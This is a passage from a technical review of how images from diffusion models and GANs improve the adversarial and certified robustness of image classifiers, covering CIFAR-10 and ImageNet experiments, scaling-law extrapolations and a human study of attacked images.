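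These explanations overlap, and the evidence so far doesn't separate them. Kua and Song acknowledge that a generator's architecture and training objective amount to assumptions about images, and that they can't distinguish the benefit of those assumptions from the benefit of repeating the training set. Under all three explanations, generated data can't make up for conditions missing from the training data unless the generator's design happens to include the right assumption about them.

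### The distance to deep networks

The theory so far covers simpler models than the networks used in practice. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) analyses the two-stage method, pseudo-labelling followed by adversarial training, for linear regression. In its simulations, the method beat adversarial training on labelled data alone when the number of dimensions was large relative to the number of labelled samples. Xing, in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, extends the analysis to neural networks with two layers, whereas the classifiers in Gowal and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments have up to 70.

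The general bounds do apply to networks of that depth, but they are often vacuous, meaning that the upper limit they place on the error is above 100%. One reason is that when the loss measures only whether a prediction is right or wrong, changing a single training image can flip a prediction, so the only safe value for the sensitivity term is its maximum of 1. Kua and Song therefore use their bound to explain the direction of trends, not to predict accuracy. They also cite evidence that many measures derived from such bounds correlate poorly with how well networks perform on new data.

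The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learning algorithm, including deep networks, but only on data from their Gaussian model or data at least as hard. Whether photographs are that hard has to be tested empirically, and their own example of black-and-white pixels shows how much the answer can depend on the data.

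## Image benchmarks with a full training set

Researchers have used standard image collections to test whether a generator fitted to 50,000 photographs will improve a deep network trained on the same photographs, a question the proofs can't settle. Gowal and colleagues started with a very crude generator. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, all extremely blurry. Adding these samples to adversarial training at a real share of 0.8 raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, to 55.37%. This gain is small but probably not due to chance, because ten networks trained without generated data averaged 54.44% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and every real share from 0.5 to 0.9 gave some improvement.

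### Better generators and nearest neighbours

Gowal and colleagues then drew a million images from each of four more capable generators: VDVAE (a variational autoencoder), BigGAN and StyleGAN2 (both GANs), and DDPM (an early diffusion model). All four had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier was always WRN-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. With the best proportion of real images for each generator, DDPM images added 6.29 points of robust accuracy and StyleGAN2 images added 3.73, while VDVAE and BigGAN images added less than 2 points each.

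Gowal and colleagues passed 10,000 images from each generator through the Inception network, along with photographs from the training and test sets, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour. If generated images were as good as new photographs, their nearest neighbours would be in the training set, the test set and the generated set about a third of the time each, a property the researchers call complementarity.

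| Added images | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour in own set | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | 0% | 0% | 100% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12% | 12% | 76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15% | 15% | 70% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28% | 27% | 45% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29% | 29% | 42% | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| Mixup | 90% | 4% | 6% | 7.71 | not tested here |

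A generated set whose images are mostly neighbours of one another is either far from real photographs or full of near-duplicates. Coverage, the team's other measure, is the share of real photographs that are the closest match for at least one generated image. It was about 49% for DDPM and 12% for the Gaussian samples, whether measured against the training or the test photographs.

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM but trained a less robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised the training set, because slightly more of its images had neighbours in the training set than in the test set (28.1% against 27.2%). With 10,000 images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Gowal and colleagues also warn that distances in Inception's feature space are only a rough guide.

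### Why blending photographs helps less

The last row of the table is for mixup, which blends two training images. Nine in ten of the blends are closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image, so mixup adds little new. This fits its poor results in adversarial training.

Whether mixup helps depends on how the network is trained. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper from much the same team, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that it helps when combined with weight averaging. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses that average for testing. It works best when the successive versions of the network are about equally good, and robust overfitting makes the later ones worse. Mixup prevents that decline but lowers peak performance, so it appears not to help without averaging. With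 averaging, it added 0.91 points. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, added 3.06 points, about half as much as a million DDPM images.

The benefits of CutMix and generated images overlap. When Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to training with DDPM images, WRN-28-10 stayed at 60.73%, while the much larger WRN-70-16 (70 layers, 267 million parameters) rose from 63.58% to 64.20%. Some overlap would be expected if both methods work partly by preventing overfitting.

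New photographs helped more than generated images, as the theory predicts. Adding 500,000 real images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection took WRN-28-10 to 63.05%, 2.3 points higher than adding one million DDPM images. However, the collection's owners have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, and most problems have no comparable supply of extra photographs.

### Breaking the conditions on purpose

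Gowal and colleagues also tested their sufficient conditions (accurate labels, a faithful generator and coverage) by violating them one at a time.

One experiment labelled the generated images with a classifier that is right on only 74.47% of test images, instead of the usual one, which is right on 95.68%. With a million DDPM images, robust accuracy fell from 60.73% to 58.15% for WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 59.83% for WRN-70-16. Without generated data, the two models reached 54.44% and 57.14%, so the weaker labeller removed roughly half of the benefit. The real photographs kept their correct labels, so the experiment doesn't cover datasets whose original labels are also unreliable.

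Testing how faithful the generator is requires a known "true" distribution, so the team treated BigGAN's output as the true distribution. They trained classifiers on mixtures of blurry Gaussian samples and BigGAN images, then attacked the classifiers on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the proportion of BigGAN images in the training mixture rose, robust error fell close to zero for networks of every size.

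To test the effect of class coverage, they kept the blurry samples at 99% of the training data and took the other 1% from BigGAN, varying the number of classes in that 1% from none to all ten. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, and it rose more in larger networks. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18, a much smaller network. A large network can evidently learn a lot from a small share of realistic images if they cover every class.

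The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to photographs, because BigGAN images must be far easier to classify robustly than the real CIFAR-10, on which no network comes near zero robust error. The experiment also left out a whole class and didn't test the subtler case in which every class is present but some condition, such as rain, is missing from all of them.

### A better diffusion model

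The largest experiment by Gowal and colleagues used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 training passes instead of 400. WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier network trained without extra data. One million images had been enough for 6.4 points of that 9-point gain.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used nearly the same recipe but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. With 50 million images and 2,000 passes, they reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table compares robust accuracy with the two generators at equal numbers of images and a budget of 8/255. Each generator had trained only on the dataset in question.

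| Dataset | No generated data | 1 million DDPM images | 1 million EDM images | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 65.54% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 38.69% | 42.67% |
| SVHN | 56.83% | 60.90% | 61.85% | 64.01% |

The last column also reflects longer training, so it overstates what the extra 49 million images contribute. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects in experiments on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10. They first varied only the number of generated images, keeping the training length at 400 passes and the share of real images at 0.3.

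| Generated images | Synthetic ratio | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint | Robust accuracy at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 4 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 10 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 20 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 100 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

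The gap between the last two columns measures robust overfitting. Without generated data, the network loses 9 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminates this loss, so early stopping makes no difference.

At a fixed real share and training length, a larger generated set only reduces how often the network sees each generated image. With 50,000 generated images, each appeared about 280 times during training, compared with about three times with 5 million. This supports the view that generated data help by reducing memorisation. It also explains why the gains level off. Over 400 passes, the network draws only 14 million generated images, so most of a 50-million-image set goes unused.

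Longer training improves robust accuracy when the generated set is large. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 passes to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated data, doubling the passes from 400 to 800 lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. Generated data remove this overfitting, which makes it worthwhile to use far more computation for training.

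Training WRN-70-16 for 2,000 passes takes about two weeks on eight A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor, at the speeds Wang and colleagues report. Generating 5 million images takes only about 11 hours on four A100s.

The share of real photographs matters less than one might expect. The best share was 0.3 with 1 million generated images. With 5 million, a share of 0.2 beat 0.3 in all three comparisons, but only by 0.05 to 0.2 points, and repeated runs of one set-up varied by about 0.12. Training on the million EDM images alone gave better results than training on the 50,000 real photographs alone. Gowal and colleagues had found the same with DDPM. The generator had learned from those same 50,000 photographs, so the advantage must lie in how adversarial training uses the data.

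Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps. With five steps, the images had an FID of 35.54 and the classifier reached 57.78% robust accuracy. With ten steps, FID fell to 2.48 and robust accuracy rose to 62.81%. With twenty, they were 1.82 and 63.35%. Further steps made no real difference. Even the poor five-step images raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points compared with using no generated data.

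None of the five conventional image alterations tested alongside EDM images improved robust accuracy. CutMix, which is very useful without generated data, lowered it from 63.35% to 62.81%.

### Using the diffusion model's internal features

Besides generating images, a diffusion model forms some internal description of what a picture contains, which it needs in order to remove noise from the picture. Huang and colleagues used this description as an extra training signal.

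Their method adds one term to the usual loss. For each training image, they add a little noise and pass the result through a frozen diffusion model, recording the activations in its middle layers. Meanwhile, the classifier processes an attacked copy of the same image. A small auxiliary network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and the extra term rewards similarity between the two:

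$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x_{\text{attacked}})),\ h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

Here *h* stands for the internal features, *g* for the auxiliary network and λ for the weight of the new term, set to 1.2. Adding this term makes training on CIFAR-10 only about 4% slower. The diffusion model and the auxiliary network are not used after training.

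The best result on CIFAR-10 was 72.03% robust and 95.13% clean accuracy, from a vision transformer trained with 50 million EDM images. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The same transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy without the new term, so the term accounts for only about half of the improvement over Wang and colleagues' 70.69%. The term helps more when data are scarcer. It added 2.4 points for a convolutional network trained without generated images, 0.7 points with 1 million generated images, and 0.6 with 20 million.

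A control experiment suggests that the benefit comes specifically from learning to generate images. Huang and colleagues took the same encoder design and trained it to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Aligning a classifier with that encoder gave 62.62% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for no alignment and 64.09% for alignment with the diffusion model.

On ImageNet, the gain from generated data has varied between studies. When Gowal and colleagues added 5 million DDPM images, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 rose by 0.86 points, to 45.30%. Huang and colleagues got much larger gains from 4 million images made by a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and from 51.62% to 54.88% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Alignment added a further 2.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The two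 studies used different networks and generators, and Huang and colleagues started from pretrained classifiers, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the larger gains. Pretraining matters a lot, since a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with generated data but no alignment reached only 48.06%, compared with 54.88% for the pretrained one.

### An attack of a different shape

All of these networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested them against ℓ2 attacks, which can change a few pixels by a large amount. The ImageNet results, averaged over three training runs, were mixed.

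| Network | Training data and method | ℓ∞ attack (used in training) | ℓ2 attack (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Photographs only | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | plus generated images | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | plus generated images and alignment | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs only | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | plus generated images | 54.88% | 50.75% |
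| ViT-B/16 | plus generated images and alignment | 55.53% | 55.81% |

For ViT-B/16, generated images improved robustness to the attack used in training by 3.3 points and reduced robustness to the other attack, ℓ2, by 2.5. The drop is probably real, since the lower ℓ2 figure had a standard deviation of about 1 point, but that is based on only three runs. ConvNeXt-B improved under both attacks. In both networks, alignment helped more against the ℓ2 attack than against the one used in training, by 4 to 5 points.

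On CIFAR-10, training with generated images improved robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images was 3.4 points more robust to the ℓ∞ attack than a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million, but half a point less robust to the ℓ2 attack.

A network resists an attack far better when it was trained against that type of attack. A WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks with 50 million generated images reached 69.78% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained the same design against ℓ2 attacks, also with 50 million generated images, and it reached 84.86% at practically the same budget. The generated data did not make up for the 15 points lost by training against a different type of attack.

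### Guarantees instead of attack tests

Attack tests give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified defences give a lower bound by computing, for a given input, a distance within which the classifier's answer provably cannot change.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the cheapest way to get such a guarantee, which is to build a network whose outputs can change only so fast as its input changes. The limit on that speed is the Lipschitz constant *L*. For ℓ2 perturbations, the guaranteed distance is

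$$\frac{\text{highest class score}-\text{second-highest class score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If *L* is 1 and the winning class leads by 0.3, no perturbation up to about 0.21 can change the answer. That is enough for the common test budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. If the lead were only 0.1, the guaranteed distance would be about 0.07 and the input would not count as certified at that budget. A certified answer can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

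Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added Wang and colleagues' EDM images to the training of four such network designs. Certified accuracy rose in all four, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the best CIFAR-10 results with and without generated images:

| Design | Perturbation budget | Without generated images | With generated images |
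|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |

The gains of 2 to 4.5 points in certified accuracy are smaller than those in adversarial training, but no future attack can undo them. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is only 41.78%, compared with 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack for Wang and colleagues' best network. Altstidl and colleagues didn't try ImageNet because certified accuracy there was still close to random guessing.

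SortNet normally uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered its best certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% when it trained on photographs alone, but raised it from 41.32% to 41.78% when it also trained on generated images. The generated images apparently prevented overfitting well enough that dropout was no longer needed. Altstidl and colleagues also found that the gap between a network's training and test accuracy predicted well how much it would gain from generated data. Ten million generated images were seldom much better than one million.

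### Does image quality explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues concluded that a lower FID leads to higher clean and robust accuracy. Their denoising experiment supports this for large differences in FID, but when the differences are small, the generator with the lower FID doesn't always give higher accuracy. An EDM generator that takes no class as input had an FID of 1.96, and a classifier trained with its images reached 62.45% robust accuracy. The class-conditional version, with ten denoising steps, had a worse FID of 2.48 but gave a robust accuracy of 62.81%. The images from the two versions also get their labels in different ways, which FID doesn't measure.

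Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested the rule more directly by repainting some of the EDM images in the style of random paintings. On CIFAR-100, classifiers did best when about half of the generated images had been repainted, although this worsened FID from 3.3 to around 13. They tested against ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, not adversarial attacks, and did not use adversarial training, so the result may not carry over. But it does show that generated images can be useful for training without closely resembling the originals.

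*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness (2023)* proposes a rival explanation for certified training, that generated images help because they are easy. It found that networks fit them faster than real ones. On this account, a network with a strict limit on its Lipschitz constant cannot fit the hardest photographs, and trying to do so distorts its decision boundary. Adding easy images makes the hard ones a smaller part of the training data, so training can focus on keeping a wide margin around the rest. In ordinary training, a network can fit the hard images and learns from them, which would explain why too many generated images can lower ordinary accuracy. But easy images are not enough by themselves, since training only on generated images made the certified results worse.

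Huang and colleagues lean towards this view for adversarial training. They measured how many independent directions in a classifier's internal features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number fell from 14 to 11 when they added generated images, and they suggest this may be because those images are easier to classify. They doubt that image quality is the most important factor, but leave the question to future work. The drop they measured is weak evidence for a general explanation.

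Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the generated set includes images that are hard to classify robustly, because accuracy on the training data fell in their experiments as the set grew. A simpler explanation for the fall is that a network can memorise 50,000 images that it sees hundreds of times, but not millions that it sees once or twice, however easy each one is.

Filtering the 1-million-image sets makes it harder to tell whether the gains come from the quality of the images or their ease, because keeping the images that a classifier labels most confidently favours easy ones. Altstidl and colleagues still saw gains with a million unfiltered images, so filtering can't explain all of the improvement. None of these studies varied quality or ease while holding the other fixed, which would be needed to separate their effects.

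### The leaderboard and its blind spots

At the start of 2023, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench that used external photographs was half a point ahead of the best one that didn't. Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained on generated data, then overtook both. By late 2025, according to Siedel and colleagues, all the top entries for adversarial robustness used generated data. A larger training run has exceeded Huang and colleagues' 72.03%, reaching about 74%, and the leader in Bunzel's 2026 comparison stood at 75.28%.

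These scores come from a favourable case. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in every class, enough to train a very good generator. Wang and colleagues also generated the same number of images for each class in their larger sets. No class is rare, so the benchmark can't test how a generator performs on a class with very few training photographs.

The headline robust accuracy is also an average over classes. If generated data raised robust accuracy by 3 points in nine classes and lowered it by 20 in the tenth, the average would still rise by 0.7 points. These studies don't break down robust accuracy by class in their main results.

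The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. If neither set includes photographs taken under a certain condition, a classifier can fail under that condition without lowering its benchmark score.

Researchers usually hold back some training images to decide when to stop training or how much generated data to use. Siedel and colleagues point out that the generator has often trained on those images too, so its samples resemble them, and tests on the held-back images overstate the benefit of generated data. Wang and colleagues held back the first 1,024 training images. The harm there was probably slight, because the final scores come from separate test images and stopping early made little difference once generated data were plentiful. With only a few hundred photographs, a generator might reproduce the held-back images almost exactly, which would make them nearly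 useless for choosing settings.

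## Scaling laws and a test with human viewers

Each additional batch of generated images tends to raise robust accuracy by less than the one before. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to work out where the gains would end. They trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10, fitted curves known as scaling laws to the results, and extended the curves to amounts of data and computation too large to use in practice.

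### The training runs

The study applied Wang and colleagues' recipe to eight convolutional networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters. The images came from seven generator settings. Five used EDM, stopped after 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps. The other two used PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and DG, a diffusion model steered by a second network that judges how real its images look. FID ranged from 35.54 for the five-step images to 1.65 for DG.

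Bartoldson and colleagues trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images with four of the settings, and stopped at 30 million with the other three. They used each image once per network, apart from some accidental repeats, and used no real photographs. Wang and colleagues had mostly kept the training length fixed, but here more images also meant longer training, so the curves measure the combined benefit of both.

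### The loss formula

The main formula has one term for the size of the network, one for the amount of data and one for what remains when both are unlimited:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

*L* is the loss on the test set, combining clean and attacked images, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of generated images. The form comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide a training budget for language models. Bartoldson and colleagues added data quality by letting two of the constants depend on FID:

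$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The fit gave *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. (Here α is an exponent, and ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) Doubling the network size shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the data does the same to the second. Neither can lower the floor, *E*′. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the floor. Because ζ is negative, they also shrink the second term, so extra samples help less.

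A network of 267 million parameters can be trained on DG images (FID 1.65) or on seven-step EDM images (FID 6.79). The team fitted a straight line to its results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, which converts the loss in each case into robust accuracy. The attack here is 40 steps of PGD, which gives accuracies about a point higher than AutoAttack does.

| Generated images | Loss, FID 1.65 | Robust accuracy, FID 1.65 | Loss, FID 6.79 | Robust accuracy, FID 6.79 |
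|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.841 | 62.7% | 0.890 | 59.0% |
| 100 million | 0.733 | 70.8% | 0.811 | 65.0% |
| Unlimited | 0.625 | 78.9% | 0.730 | 71.0% |

Training on an unlimited supply of the poorer images gives about the same loss as training on 100 million of the better ones. The floor is 0.561 for DG and 0.667 for the seven-step images, and the rest of the loss in the bottom row comes from the limited size of the network. Like the generator's bias in the estimate of a mean, the floor remains however many samples are added. The published constants have two or three digits, so rounding could shift these losses by up to about 0.03.

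For generated sets of fewer than about 330,000 images, the formula predicts a lower loss for the poorer images than for the better ones. That is far below the 5 million images in the smallest run, and the prediction is probably an artefact of the equation. The formula would therefore be a bad guide for choosing a generator for a small project. It also fitted the five-step images badly, so the team built a more complicated formula in which poor images make a network overfit sooner.

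### Dividing the computation

A step of adversarial training takes about as much computation as 27 passes of an image through the network, compared with about three in ordinary training. Most of the extra computation comes from the ten PGD steps. Because each training step takes so much computation, it matters how the compute budget is divided between a larger network and more images.

Bartoldson and colleagues took the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation *C* and recorded its network size *N* and number of images *D*. They then fitted *N* ∝ *C*^a and *D* ∝ *C*^b.

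| Images | Exponent for network size | Exponent for data | With ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, five steps (FID 35.54) | 0.73 | 0.27 | network 5.4 times larger, 1.9 times the images |
| PFGM++ (FID 1.76) | 0.56 | 0.43 | network 3.6 times larger, 2.7 times the images |

Most of any extra computation should go into a larger network when the images are poor, but the split is closer to even when they are good, as in the Chinchilla results for text. The main formula doesn't show this shift, because its exponents depend only on α and β and stay at about one half whatever the FID. The more complicated formula does favour larger networks at high budgets when the images are imperfect.

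According to all the fits, Wang and colleagues' best network was too big for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher. Because it is smaller, it also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

### The record and the predicted ceiling

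The largest run trained a network of 366 million parameters on 300 million different generated images, using some more than once for a total of 500 million samples. The team also mixed in one real photograph for every seven generated images. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A smaller run with no real photographs still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

With perfect images (an FID of 0) and an unlimited network and dataset, the loss falls to *E* = 0.48, which converts to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. This is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report, but no existing generator makes perfect images. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84% for DG images and about 76% for the seven-step images.

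Getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The formula's best split of that computation is a network of around 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion perfect images. The record run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 700 million times fewer. Progress since then has been slow, with the leader in 2026 only 1.6 points ahead of the 2024 record.

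### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Even unlimited data would leave a tenth of the images misclassified, possibly because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. The original label is then wrong, and no classifier should give it.

AutoAttack made the record network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people, all members of the research team, labelled the attacked version of each image and then the clean version, marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network,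 for example a dog where there had been a horse. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear.

The team then estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, assuming people would get all 7,371 remaining images right. The average was 90.46%, so for the average viewer about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. This accuracy is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, and the paper presents the match as support for the prediction.

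The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, which the paper puts at 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. They must therefore have mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the clean versions too, so around a third of the human error comes from the ordinary difficulty of recognising what is in tiny, blurry photographs.

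Human accuracy also depends on which network the attacker was trying to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often. Attacks on an undefended network look like faint noise, so people would presumably classify the attacked images almost as accurately as clean ones. If so, human accuracy should keep falling as networks become more robust, and there is no obvious reason for it to level off at the same value as the scaling curve.

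Still, the basic finding seems right, and others have seen the same thing. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed a lecture audience two attacked images that stayed within the 8/255 budget. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are only anecdotal evidence, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* had provided more thorough evidence in 2020, using pictures of digits deliberately altered to change what people see. When the budget limited the number of altered pixels, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 images.

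*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives a theoretical limit on certified accuracy from the fact that some photographs are ambiguous even before an attack, such as a dog seen from behind that could pass for a cat. Requiring one answer across a whole neighbourhood of each image makes the classes overlap more, which raises the lowest error any classifier can reach. Because the limit applies to certified accuracy, it can't be compared directly with scores under AutoAttack.

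Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, since the team looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong. Correcting another network's score in the same way would require a separate human study.

### The errors people don't share

The other 1,902 failures are on images that people (or one person and GPT-4) could still recognise. They account for 19 percentage points of error, far more than the invalid images do.

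Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain the remaining vulnerability differently. They took 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues, and searched from random noise for images that each network would assign to a class with over 90% confidence. They then measured the number of independent directions in which those images vary. Photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions. For an ordinary network, the images found by the search vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, so nearly any image has a confidently misclassified one close by. For the most robust networks, the number fell to about 250. Most of the images found for these networks still look like noise to a person, although those for a few classes, such as horse and deer, begin to be recognisable.

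On this account, the networks must improve a lot before faulty test images become the main obstacle. The evidence is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't show that reducing the number of directions would itself make a network robust. The 90% threshold is also strange for robust networks, whose confidence on photographs they classify correctly is typically 60% to 70%.

### How far the curves can be trusted

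The formula is accurate when extrapolated a short way beyond the grid. For the record run it predicts about 73.7% under PGD, or 72.7% under AutoAttack, and the real result was a point higher, perhaps because the training data included real photographs. But that run used only about six times as much computation as the largest run in the grid, while the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is about 4 billion times as much.

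The team's three fitting methods disagree long before that. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which convert to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The highest accuracy comes from the fit that sets no floor on the loss. The other two fits predict that accuracy with perfect images would level off at 89.8% and 86.8%.

The Chinchilla fitting method, which Bartoldson and colleagues adapted, can leave a formula's constants poorly determined. Using four published sets of training runs, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for alternative constants that fitted the data at least as well as the standard ones. At 300 times the largest computation in the data, these equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed for a given loss. The paper didn't test the CIFAR-10 runs, but the CIFAR-10 fit has the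 same weakness. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted five constants to what seem to be only 28 runs, because they left out small networks trained on large datasets. Putting those runs back changed the constants very little, which is somewhat reassuring. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original Chinchilla fitting had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants noticeably biased the predictions.

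The straight line that converts loss into accuracy gives 126% at a loss of zero, so it has to bend somewhere. The team fitted it to networks whose losses, by the formula, were no lower than about 0.73, and the 90% plateau assumes that it is still straight at 0.48. I think a ceiling below 100% is well supported, mainly because of the invalid images, but that the 90% figure is a rough guess.

A parallel study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), found smaller gains. Across 320 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%. The study used at most 1 million generated images, though, so extra computation could go only into larger networks, stronger training attacks or more passes over the same data. Networks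 trained with generated data improved faster than those trained without it.

They also failed to reproduce one of Gowal and colleagues' results, getting 59.92% where the original paper had 63.58%, despite following the published set-up closely. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the 3-point margin by which Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record. Small implementation details evidently matter as much as a large increase in scale, and a curve fitted to one laboratory's runs may not hold for another's.

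Scaling curves differ for other kinds of attack and data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as coloured masks, noise and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Careful data selection mattered more than volume. The best model was trained on a curated dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to it but did not match it. Six people shown masked pictures stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, so the human limit near 90% is specific to the attack on CIFAR-10. The study is a poor test of generated data because most of its models were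 ordinary ones trained on real images.

For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models need fewer examples in adversarial training but more computation. Some of the CIFAR-10 team have since studied the computation a model uses when it answers. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that this computation protects vision-language models mainly when they have already had adversarial training, so it can add to robust training but doesn't replace it.

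For small or biased datasets, the biggest gap in the scaling work is how it varied image quality. Five of the seven settings used the same generator with different numbers of denoising steps, and all seven used generators trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Their worse images were rougher but still covered the range of each class well. A generator trained on a few hundred photographs can instead produce sharp images that leave out most of what the class looks like. Because copying training images improves FID, the formula would predict the highest ceiling for a generator that memorised its photographs.

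## Experiments with small training sets

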